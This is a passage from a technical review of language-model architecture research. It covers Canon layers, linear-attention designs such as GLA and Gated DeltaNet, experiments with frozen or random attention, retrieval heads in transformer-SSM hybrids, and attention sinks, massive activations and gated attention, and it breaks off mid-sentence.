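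A more serious confound in Part 4.2 is that the Canon transformers also use a different position encoding. They apply RoPE to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, because this had worked best with Canon layers in the small models. The large runs include neither an ordinary transformer with this change nor a Canon transformer without it, so the gains can be attributed only to the two changes together. Canon layers did help small transformers with full RoPE, so the position encoding probably does not explain all of the gains.

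The large runs also could not confirm the account based on learning, which predicts a benefit for multi-step reasoning. Allen-Zhu told models when Ann was born and that Bob was born in the same year, then asked for Bob's birth year. With three possible years, almost every model did little better than guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%. The MMLU gains may therefore have had another cause.

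### What a more elaborate design was supplying

The other 48 runs in Part 4.2 trained linear models, whose memory has a fixed size. Two of the designs, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet, store keys and values in a matrix $S_t$ but update it differently:

$$\text{GLA:}\quad S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^\top$$

$$\text{Gated DeltaNet:}\quad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

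Here $\alpha_t$ controls how fast old memories fade and $\beta_t$ how strongly the model writes new ones. GLA adds each new value to the memory. Gated DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which first reads what the memory already returns for the key, then writes only the correction. Suppose the memory returns 3 for a key of length 1, and the new value is 5. Ignoring fading, GLA would then return 8, while Gated DeltaNet at full writing strength would return 5.

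The usual versions of these designs also divide parameters and memory differently. Allen-Zhu therefore built improved versions of both, matched in size, and trained them on the same data. All of them already had a short convolution at point B, so adding Canon meant adding layers at A, C and D. The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks.

| Parameters | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | Lead | GLA with Canon | Gated DeltaNet with Canon | Lead |
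|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 1.1 | 59.7 | 59.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 0.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 0.0 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 0.2 |

With Canon, Gated DeltaNet's lead nearly disappears, and the two designs' training losses are almost the same. On MMLU alone, Gated DeltaNet still leads by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 1.0 at 8 billion, down from 2.8 and 1.8 without Canon.

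An invented example shows why it helps to add Canon to both designs. Suppose that mixing neighbouring tokens can add up to 3 points to a model's score, and that the delta rule provides 1 of them. Without Canon, Gated DeltaNet leads by 1 point, and researchers credit its more sophisticated memory. With Canon, both designs get all 3 points and score the same. If the delta rule's 1 point had come from something unrelated to mixing, Gated DeltaNet would still lead by 1 point after Canon was added.

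These runs also provide the four scores needed to calculate an interaction, because they cover every combination of delta rule and Canon, each trained from scratch. The interaction is −1.4 points at 1.3 billion parameters, −0.7 at 3 billion and −0.2 at 8 billion, so using both ingredients raises the score by less than the sum of their separate gains. We would expect this if the delta rule mostly helped models use nearby tokens, as Allen-Zhu suggests, but it would also happen if the two ingredients improved the same answers in different ways. A more direct test would measure how much Gated DeltaNet's memory contributes from the last three tokens, with and without Canon.

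In a comparison of Gated DeltaNet with Mamba-2, another linear model, equalising the convolution removed only part of the difference. Sieberling and colleagues trained both at about 300 million parameters, with these perplexities:

| Convolution in both models | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.26 | 18.93 | 1.33 |
| Fixed weights | 19.30 | 18.75 | 0.55 |
| Weights that depend on the current token | 18.72 | 17.95 | 0.77 |

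Mamba-2 with the more flexible convolution matches Gated DeltaNet with the fixed one. Sieberling and colleagues take this as a sign that improving the convolution may be worth more than redesigning the memory. But Gated DeltaNet remains ahead when both models have the same convolution, so its memory seems to add a benefit that the convolution doesn't.

Removing the convolution from a single design is a less reliable way to find out what it contributes. In Part 4.1, Mamba-2 without its built-in convolution did no better than GLA without one. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* reports an even larger effect in a one-layer Mamba, whose recall fell from 100% to 6% without the convolution. That is about what guessing among the 16 values in the input would give, so the model still remembered the values but not which key each belonged to. Okpekpe and Orvieto, by contrast, found that Mamba's recall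 was robust to removing the convolution. The results may differ because the one-layer model already lacked several other components. On a recall task with longer and more variable gaps between keys and values, *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* reports 93.4% accuracy for a Mamba trained without short convolutions, which had learned to perform induction across two layers instead.

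## Which capabilities need attention that depends on the input?

An attention head, unlike a Canon layer, computes its weights from the text, so it can attend to different positions in different inputs. To find out which capabilities need this flexibility, researchers have frozen attention, made it random or replaced it with a memory of fixed size. These changes most impair retrieval of specific information from earlier in the input, and a small number of heads seem to do most of this retrieval.

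### Two kinds of random attention

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained two altered versions of a Llama-style transformer. In Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices keep their random starting values while the rest of the model is trained. The attention weights still depend on the text, because the model still computes its queries and keys from the text. In MixiT, each head has a fixed table of random attention weights, so position 10 always gives position 4 the same weight, whatever the tokens are.

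Comparing the ordinary model with Frozen-QK shows what learned queries and keys contribute, and comparing Frozen-QK with MixiT shows how much it helps for attention to depend on the input at all. The first six rows below give accuracy. The last two give log perplexity, which is the average loss, so lower is better.

| Task | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the partner of one item | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
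| Repeated induction | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Check whether brackets balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Add two numbers modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Judge whether a review is positive | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Predict Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Predict educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

In repeated induction, the model finds the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token, then repeats this with the token it found, for up to 16 steps. In the retrieval task, the input contains between 1 and 30 key-value pairs. A model that picked at random from the values in the input would be right about 13% of the time, so MixiT's 11% accuracy suggests that it could not match keys to values.

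MixiT does well on addition because the digits are always in the same places. The sentiment of a review depends on its words taken together, so the model doesn't have to find a particular word. On addition and brackets, MixiT improved with more heads, which give the MLPs more random mixtures to use.

On Wikipedia text, Frozen-QK's perplexity is about a third higher than the ordinary model's. Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as competitive at language modelling, but the log scale makes the gap look small. Fixing the attention pattern still does more damage than freezing the queries and keys. The step from Frozen-QK to MixiT accounts for about 70% of the gap between the ordinary model and MixiT on Wikipedia text, and about 90% on web text.

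They take MixiT's poor language modelling as support for the idea that language models need learned patterns such as induction heads. The result is less specific, because MixiT removes every mechanism that chooses where to attend based on the input and also replaces rotary position encoding with a learned vector for each position.

### How induction heads form around frozen weights

Ignoring position encoding and scaling, the attention score between positions $t$ and $s$ is

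$$(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s) = h_t^\top M h_s, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

where $h_t$ and $h_s$ are the residual-stream vectors. Frozen-QK fixes $M$ but lets the vectors change, so the rest of the model can learn to write vectors that suit $M$.

Suppose A is the vector $(1,0)$, B is $(0,1)$, and the random $M$ swaps the two coordinates. The current token is A, and the induction head should attend to the position after the earlier A. If the previous-token head records "preceded by A" as $(1,0)$, the score at that position is 0, while a position preceded by B scores 1. But the previous-token head's value and output matrices can learn to record A as $(0,1)$ and B as $(1,0)$. The position preceded by A then scores 1 and the one preceded by B scores 0, as induction requires.

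Dong and colleagues found this kind of circuit in a trained Frozen-QK model. One head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and one in the second layer attended to the correct value. They also proved that, for bounded inputs, a single layer with frozen random queries and keys, followed by an MLP, can approximate any continuous function whose outputs each depend only on the current and earlier inputs. The proof doesn't limit the number of heads, so it doesn't contradict the lower bound on one-layer induction. It also doesn't show that training would find such an approximation.

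MixiT can't form the circuit because the position it needs to attend to depends on the input. The answer is at position 2 in A B C A and at position 3 in C A B A, but the weights that a MixiT head at position 4 gives to those positions don't change between the two sequences. The MLPs could in principle compute the answer from the mixture, but they would have to handle every possible arrangement, and MixiT's accuracy fell rapidly as the number of pairs grew.

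Researchers therefore can't prevent induction heads by freezing the queries and keys. If few-shot learning survived in a Frozen-QK model, they might wrongly conclude that it did not need induction.

### A task that frozen queries and keys did not solve

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, found the opposite on a different task. Each prompt contained 32 labelled points from two overlapping clusters, whose positions changed from prompt to prompt, and the model had to label one more point. The ordinary model reached 78.3% accuracy, against a theoretical best of 84.6%. The model with frozen queries and keys reached 49.6%, the same as guessing. They conclude that the model has to learn how to compare points.

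The type of input may explain part of the difference. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, every token has its own trainable vector, so training can arrange the vectors to suit the frozen matrices. In Chaudhry and Gadkari's, the inputs are points in 16 dimensions, and one learned linear map has to embed all of them. Tuning may matter too. Dong and colleagues searched over learning rates and model sizes for each version, while Chaudhry and Gadkari list one learning rate and one small model with two layers of four heads.

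Their other results suggest that this small model was hard to train. When they put each point and its label in separate tokens, accuracy was 49.4% even though the queries and keys were trainable. When they flipped 20% of the labels, accuracy was 53.3%. A score at chance in this setup is therefore weak evidence that the missing component is necessary.

The task shouldn't strictly need learned comparisons either. The first MLP could reverse the sign of every point with one of the two labels. The next attention layer could then average the results with nearly equal weights, which would give the direction from one cluster to the other. A wider search over learning rates and longer training would help show whether Frozen-QK can't represent a solution or training just fails to find one.

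### What gated convolutions could not recall

MixiT is too crude to use as a language model, but researchers have built practical models whose mixing weights don't depend on the input. Gated convolutions, which were popular around 2023, combine earlier tokens using learned weights that depend only on distance, then multiply the result by a signal computed from the input. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models to compare several of these designs with attention. The best gated convolutions had a perplexity up to 2.1 points higher than attention.

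Most of the gap came from associative recall in ordinary text. After one mention of "Tim Rice", for example, the model should expect "Rice" the next time it sees "Tim". Arora and colleagues counted a token as recall if it completed a repeated pair of tokens that was not too common in the training data. They then calculated recall's share of the gap as

$$\text{share} = \frac{|T_R|\;\Delta\log\phi_R}{|T|\;\Delta\log\phi},$$

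where $|T_R|$ and $|T|$ are the numbers of recall tokens and all tokens, $\phi_R$ and $\phi$ are the perplexities on them, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two models. Recall tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average.

In one comparison, a transformer with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.16 on recall tokens, while Hyena, a gated convolution model with 158 million parameters, had 5.00. Hyena was slightly better on all other tokens. Even with 1.4 billion parameters, Hyena did worse on recall than a transformer with 70 million.

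These recall tokens are almost the same ones that HAPAX leaves out of the loss, apart from the very common pairs. So the advantage Arora and colleagues found for attention was largely in copying.

Earlier tests had missed the problem because they required recalling only one item at a fixed position and used a small vocabulary. Real text requires many recalls over different distances, and a convolution with fixed weights can't adjust the distance to suit the input. Arora and colleagues proved that the width a gated convolution needs for such a task grows with the length of the input, while attention can do it with a fixed width. They also built hybrids that added attention to the convolutions. Applying attention only to repeated pairs, in fewer than a tenth of the layers, removed most of the difference in recall. Hybrids with sparse attention could close 97.4% of the overall gap.

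### Retrieval with a fixed-size memory

In newer linear models, such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, what the model stores and forgets depends on the input, but its memory still has a fixed size. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tested whether this fixed size limits retrieval.

Each prompt gave five people's birth years in ordinary sentences and then asked for the first person's. Allen-Zhu inserted varying amounts of unrelated Wikipedia text between the sentences. Choosing at random among the five years would score 20%. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter models.

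| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | at most 50.2% |

Smaller linear models did worse, with accuracy as low as 72.5% at 500 tokens. This weakness did not show up in standard benchmark scores. In one pair of models, both with Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet averaged 67.9 over 13 benchmarks and the transformer averaged 67.1. With 2,000 unrelated tokens, Gated DeltaNet retrieved the birth year 68.2% of the time, while the transformer retrieved it 98.2% of the time.

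A linear model's memory is large enough for the task. At 8 billion parameters, each layer can store about a million numbers, and the prompt contains only five relevant names and years. Allen-Zhu suggests that the difficulty is learning what to keep. The question comes last, so a linear model has to store the birth years before the input shows that they are needed, while a transformer can search the prompt for the answer after reading the question.

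Another retrieval test in the same study supports this explanation. When the text contained a single artificial sentence about a "magic number", every model scored at least 99.4% at about 500 tokens, probably because such a sentence is easy to recognise as worth keeping. Larger linear models were better at retrieving birth years, and Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that much longer training would make them reliable. The evidence shows only that linear models learn retrieval much more slowly than transformers.

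Attention doesn't guarantee success either. With 4,000 unrelated tokens in the input, an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter transformer was right only 39.8% of the time, while one with Canon layers and a changed position encoding was right 93.1% of the time.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

If attention matters mainly for retrieval, we should be able to find the heads that perform it. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traces retrieval in multiple-choice questions to two kinds of head. A gather head collects the content of each answer option at the option's last token, usually a line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the last token of the best option and retrieves that option's letter.

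Llama-3.1-8B still scored 66% on MMLU after being cut down to its first 18 layers, with only one attention head left in each of the last two. Removing either of those two heads reduced the score to about 25%, the same as guessing, but hardly changed the model's scores on tests of factual knowledge.

The full model depends much less on any one head. On a task that required looking up a value in a list of 20 pairs, its accuracy was 85.6%, which fell to 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. Cutting the model down had evidently removed other heads that could do some of the same work.

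Bick and colleagues also studied Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. They disabled nine attention heads at the final position only, so the heads could still gather information at other positions but could not aggregate it at the last one. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. But they had chosen those nine heads for their importance to MMLU. When they ranked heads on the separate look-up task instead, disabling the top ten lowered MMLU only from 65.1% to 63.0%, and it took 50 heads to bring it down to 37.7%. Retrieval in Zamba2 depends on attention, but the number of heads involved depends on how researchers choose them.

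Mamba models use the same two steps, though their patterns are more blurred and the steps are spread over more heads. To see which step works less well without attention, Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting model scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%.

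They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time, with no further training. Most replacements had little effect or made performance worse, but restoring the layer with the main aggregate heads raised MMLU to 50%. Restoring one of that layer's heads gave 44%, and restoring two gave 50%. Restoring the layer before it, which contained the gather head, brought no comparable gain. This makes sense, because gathering covers only a short stretch of text, while aggregating requires a choice among distant positions.

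This experiment comes close to measuring what a mechanism adds to a model that lacks it. That is usually hard with separately trained models, but here every Mamba-2 layer had learned to reproduce Llama's activations, so Llama's heads could still use its output.

### Keeping only the retrieval heads

Researchers can use hybrids to test directly whether a few heads perform retrieval. If so, a model that keeps only those heads and replaces the rest with a fixed-size memory should retrieve nearly as well as the original. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.2-1B in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They ablated each of the model's 512 heads in turn, kept those whose removal most hurt performance on the look-up task, and replaced the others with recurrent heads. They then trained the hybrid to imitate the original model.

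| Heads kept | Look-up task | Extracting facts from web pages | Maths problems | MMLU | Last word of a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 39.2 | 50.7 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 40.3 | 53.6 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 34.4 | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 34.0 | 43.0 | 55.0 |
| 512 (original) | 99.3 | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.0 | 60.1 |

The hybrid's average score on these five tests was 49% of the original's with no attention heads and 95% with ten. On six tests of knowledge and common sense, the hybrid matched the original with or without attention, which is strong evidence that those tests hardly depend on attention.

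The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because about nine tenths of the improvement came from the first two tests, and Bick and colleagues used the first to choose the heads. On MMLU, ten heads recovered about half of what attention could provide, judging by a model that kept all 512 heads, went through the same training and scored 45.0. The rest of the benefit must come from heads that rank lower on the look-up task.

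The choice of heads mattered more than the number. Hybrids that kept all 128 heads in four evenly spaced layers scored between 89% and 98% of the original's average, depending on which four layers they kept. But hybrids that keep whole layers are only a rough comparison for one that keeps ten hand-picked heads. Hybrids with the same number of heads, chosen in different ways, would be a closer comparison.

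Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *HydraHead*. They converted Qwen3-1.7B into hybrids that kept full attention in a quarter of the heads and used Gated DeltaNet in the others. For one hybrid, they chose the full-attention heads using activation patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in the hidden answer. They also used path patching, which changes only what one head passes to another, to find earlier heads that passed information to the important ones. The other hybrid kept the same fixed quarter of heads in every layer.

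| Retrieval test | Fixed quarter of heads | Heads chosen by patching |
|---|---|---|
| One item, 16,000–32,000 tokens | 85.6% | 98.7% |
| One item, 64,000–256,000 tokens | 62.6% | 81.7% |
| One item among similar ones, 16,000–32,000 tokens | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| One item among similar ones, 64,000–256,000 tokens | 13.7% | 25.9% |

Picking heads at random within each layer worked about as well as the fixed choice, but picking them at random from the whole network was noticeably worse. So an arbitrary quarter of the heads is not enough for the best retrieval, and patching finds heads that contribute more to retrieval than average.

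The comparison has two weaknesses. Tan and colleagues chose the heads using shorter versions of the retrieval tasks they used to evaluate the models. The chosen heads were also concentrated in later layers, so the two hybrids differed both in which heads they kept and in how their attention was distributed across layers.

### A particular circuit or access to past tokens?

These experiments support the claim that models learn to retrieve details from a long input far more easily if some part of them, even a very small one, can search the earlier tokens directly. They give much weaker evidence about which circuit does the searching. A head that searches could belong to an induction circuit, a gather-and-aggregate circuit or something else. The look-up task used to select the ten heads in Llama would favour any head that helps with look-up, so we cannot infer from the hybrid's success which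 circuit they form.

It is also unclear how much the identity of the heads matters, because the hybrids inherited them already trained. A retrieval head from Llama already has the right weights, while the recurrent heads around it have to be trained from scratch. Models that never inherited such heads can still learn to retrieve. Zamba2 learned to use its attention layers for aggregation, although no one assigned them that role, and the sparse attention in Arora and colleagues' hybrids was also free to learn its own patterns. This suggests that access to past tokens is what limits retrieval, and that training can build a suitable circuit wherever a model has that access.

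To separate the two explanations, one could keep attention in the same ten places in Llama but reset those heads' weights before training the hybrid. If retrieval recovered fully, access to past tokens at those places would be enough. If it did not, the trained weights would matter too, at least for the amount of training the hybrid received. Repeating the test with ten random places would show whether the location matters.

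Recurrent heads also do some of the retrieval. Bick and colleagues studied a hybrid that kept 20 attention heads alongside 492 recurrent heads. They ablated heads one at a time and found that look-up was seriously damaged by the loss of any one of 11 attention heads or any one of five recurrent heads. When they cut the recurrent memory to a sixteenth of its size and kept all 20 attention heads, look-up accuracy fell from 99.3% to 72.6%. Knowledge scores barely changed, so the model had not simply become worse at everything.

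## Are attention sinks and massive activations needed for good performance?

Often no earlier token is relevant to an attention head, but the head's attention weights must still sum to one. In many trained transformers, such heads put most of their attention on one uninformative token, usually the first, called an attention sink. The same token often carries massive activations, a few values in the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Both patterns are common, but researchers have trained models that lack one or both and perform as well as models that have them. It is harder to tell whether these models no longer need the function that the patterns served or perform it in another way.

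### How a head does nothing

Suppose a head reads 100 tokens and none of them matches its query. If every token scores 0, the head averages all 100 values and adds irrelevant information to the residual stream. If the first token acts as a sink and scores 10 instead, it receives 99.6% of the attention, and the head adds almost nothing as long as that token's value vector is close to zero. When a matching token appears with a score of 15, it receives 99.3% of the attention and the head works normally despite the sink.

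*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for one task, in which a model must act on a trigger and otherwise do nothing. A one-layer model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token wherever there is no trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do so at some position. ReLU attention needs no sink because its weights can all be zero. The proof applies to language models only to the extent that their attention heads perform a similar task.

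Massive activations can make a sink easier to form because of RMSNorm, the normalisation that most current models apply before each attention layer and MLP:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the vector $h$. With four values, $(1000, 1, 2, -1)$ and $(1000, -3, 0, 2)$ both normalize to almost exactly $(2, 0, 0, 0)$. A token with a massive activation therefore produces nearly the same key regardless of the text, and heads can learn queries that match it. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced this process in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers write the large values, which stay in the residual stream until late layers cancel them.

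### Removing one without the other

Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks depend on massive activations by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of heads whose attention to a sink exceeds a set threshold.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
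| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each channel, set by the current representation | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate for each head, set by the current representation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate for all heads, set by the current representation | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate for each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

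The extra normalisation limits how much any block can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh squashes each value separately, so one huge value can't shrink the others. Both changes removed most of the massive activations without raising perplexity. The sinks remained, so models can evidently form them in other ways.

A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. Gates that depended on the current representation and differed between heads nearly eliminated sinks but also removed massive activations. Sun and colleagues reduced sinks without removing massive activations by counting only positions 1,024 to 5,120 towards the loss. The sink ratio fell to 8.0%, the largest activation rose to 42,365, and perplexity stayed at 10.1.

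In another comparison from the same study, increasing the size of each head from 8 dimensions to 128 raised the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0% and lowered perplexity from 11.3 to 10.1. This does not establish that sinks improve performance, because larger heads can help a model in many ways, and the gated models reached the same perplexity with hardly any sinks.

### Gated attention in larger training runs

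The gate came from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, who tested more than 30 variants. Their preferred version changes a head's output $Y$ to

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta),$$

where $X$ is the normalised representation of the current token, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ squashes each result to between 0 and 1. The table compares versions of a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token. Each version trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

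| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| On each value of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Shared between heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On value vectors, before attention mixes them | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
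| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

Extra parameters don't explain the improvement. The best gate adds 201 million parameters, but adding the same number as extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A gate with one number per head adds 1.6 million parameters and provides most of the benefit.

The last row shows that removing sinks doesn't explain all of the improvement either. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can't shut off a head's output, and it left the sinks almost intact, yet it produced nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinearity the gate adds. Without a gate, a head's value and output matrices combine into a single linear map, which limits what the head can compute.

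They also trained 1.7-billion-parameter dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, on 3.5 trillion tokens. They narrowed the gated model's MLPs to keep the model sizes equal. The gate eliminated the sink, and perplexity fell slightly, from 6.180 to 6.130. In a deeper 1.7-billion-parameter model with a higher learning rate, training diverged without the gate but succeeded with it.

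Sinks made little difference to performance on long inputs within the trained length. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 on a long-context benchmark and the ordinary one scored 79.5. After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens by changing their position encoding, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that this evidence covers only contexts much shorter than those now in use.

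### Does the gate do the sink's job?

Gated models that perform well without attention sinks show that a model doesn't need sinks to perform well. They don't show whether a model needs what sinks do, because a gate near zero also keeps a head from contributing much to the output. To show that this function is unnecessary too, researchers would need a model that performs well even when its heads have no way to withhold their contribution.

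The gating experiments suggest that the gate replaces the sink as a way to turn a head off in some contexts and leave it on in others. A gate with a fixed setting can't do this, and fixed gates left most sinks in place. A gate on value vectors is also an inadequate substitute, because it depends on the token the head attends to rather than the token whose representation the head is updating.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, gave heads a way to do nothing without adding a gate. Each head $h$ gets a phantom key that belongs to no token and has a value of zero. The attention weights become

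$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the usual score and $b_h$ is a learned number that sets how strongly the phantom attracts attention. The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. In models with 124 million parameters, attention to the first token fell from 6.0% to 0.5%, and the phantom took 31%. The first token's value vector, which had shrunk to 0.42 times the usual length in the ordinary model, returned to normal.

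The phantom's share of attention rose with model size, from 12% at 10 million parameters to 54% at 350 million. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with a similar device, the share was between 34% and 48%. But the phantom lowered the loss by only 0.0185 nats at 10 million parameters and 0.0052 at 124 million. Ordinary models apparently get most of the same benefit from the sinks they learn to form.

Wang also found that adding a gate on value vectors to the phantom lowered the loss by a further 0.0054 nats at 124 million parameters and 0.0089 at 350 million. Unlike a sink, such a gate can weaken irrelevant content in the tokens a head reads. A gated model may therefore beat an ordinary one even if the ordinary model's sinks do no harm.

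### Taking massive activations away without a replacement

Limiting activations directly, with and without a gate, is a better test of their function. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and capped the values in the residual stream.

| Cap on activations | Final loss, no gate | Final loss, gated attention |
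|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| 10 | Training diverged | 1.960 |

Training without a gate also diverged at a cap of 100, but with a gate, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. The ungated model evidently needed its large values for something the gate could do instead, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue is rescaling. A large value inside a normalisation shrinks the other values, much as a large attention score shrinks the other attention weights.

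DynamicTanh did no harm in Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, but it raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216 in the 2-billion-parameter models of Qiu, Huang and colleagues. The learning rate may explain much of the difference. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003, while the ordinary 2-billion-parameter model used 0.0043. DynamicTanh failed to train at 0.0043 and succeeded only at 0.0005, the lowest rate that Qiu, Huang and colleagues tried. Models may need massive activations, or a substitute, mainly to stay stable at high learning rates. Comparing the ordinary and DynamicTanh models at the same low rate would test this.

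Some large values remain even with gated attention. A few dimensions are unusually large for nearly every token in Qwen3-Next, an Alibaba model with such a gate, and in gpt-oss. Adding another small gate after each normalisation reduced these values too, and lowered the loss of the 2-billion-parameter model from 1.957 to 1.951. Again, the model stopped relying on extreme values once it had an explicit way to rescale.

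Even so, the function may not be indispensable. The model trained only on later positions had few sinks and no gate, yet its perplexity was normal. Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby text, which matters less when a model never has to predict from short contexts. A direct test would penalise attention to the first token while training models with and without a gate. Any general damage from the penalty should affect both, so if only the ungated model got worse, its heads probably needed a way to output almost nothing.

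### Sinks that suppress and sinks that broadcast

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. A suppressing sink silences a head, as the argument so far assumes every sink does. Its value vector is near zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of ordinary size and adds roughly the same vector to every patch that attends to it. The two look identical in a map of attention weights.

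Interventions on trained models confirmed the difference between suppressing and broadcasting sinks. Setting a suppressing sink's value to zero changed little, while replacing it with an ordinary token's value was disruptive. Setting a broadcasting sink's value to zero substantially changed the model's final representations. Replacing it with the value from a different image's sink did much less damage, so most of what these sinks broadcast was the same for every image.

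Fesser and colleagues then trained large vision transformers with a gate, a separate pathway for sharing information between patches, or both. They penalized models with the pathway for passing shared information through attention. In an earlier toy experiment, a model had ignored the pathway until they added this penalty.

| Model | Broadcasting sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (VOC12) |
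|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 0.602 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 3.80 | 0.610 | 0.595 |
| Shared pathway and penalty | 0.04 | 0.549 | 0.527 |
| Gate, shared pathway and penalty | 0.53 | 0.606 | 0.610 |

The gate reduced suppressing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, as in language models, but broadcasting sinks became about 40 times as common. Counting all sinks together would therefore suggest that gating creates them. The model with the fewest broadcasting sinks performed worst, but this doesn't prove that it needed them. The penalty may have hurt performance in other ways, and the model that combined the penalty with a gate performed well.

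These results don't carry over directly to language models. In most language models, the first token can't attend to later ones, so it has no information about the rest of the text to pass on. It could still supply a fixed vector that is useful for processing later tokens. Researchers should therefore check the size of a sink's value vector before assuming that a gate can replace it.

### GPT-2's own sink circuit

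Sinks that do the same job can also arise from different circuits. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studies the smallest GPT-2 model, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The first MLP turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations. Each head also adds a fixed bias to its queries, and the key matrix makes this bias match the massive activations. This pulls every token's attention toward position 1, regardless of what else its query contains.

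Setting the query biases to zero reduced attention to the first position to 45% of its normal level. Giving position 1 the vector for position 2 reduced it to 3%. Erasing the identity of the first token made almost no difference. Zeroing three columns of each key matrix, at the coordinates of the massive activations, reduced attention to the first position to 65%, while zeroing three random columns had no effect.

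GPT-2 uses this circuit, but many other models form sinks without query biases. A design that prevents sinks in one architecture may therefore not prevent them in another.

### Do massive activations regulate gradients?

The explanations above concern the forward pass, in which a model computes its predictions. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes that massive activations arise because of the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. In this account, sinks cause massive activations instead of the reverse.

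The gradient that reaches the value vector of token $s$ is

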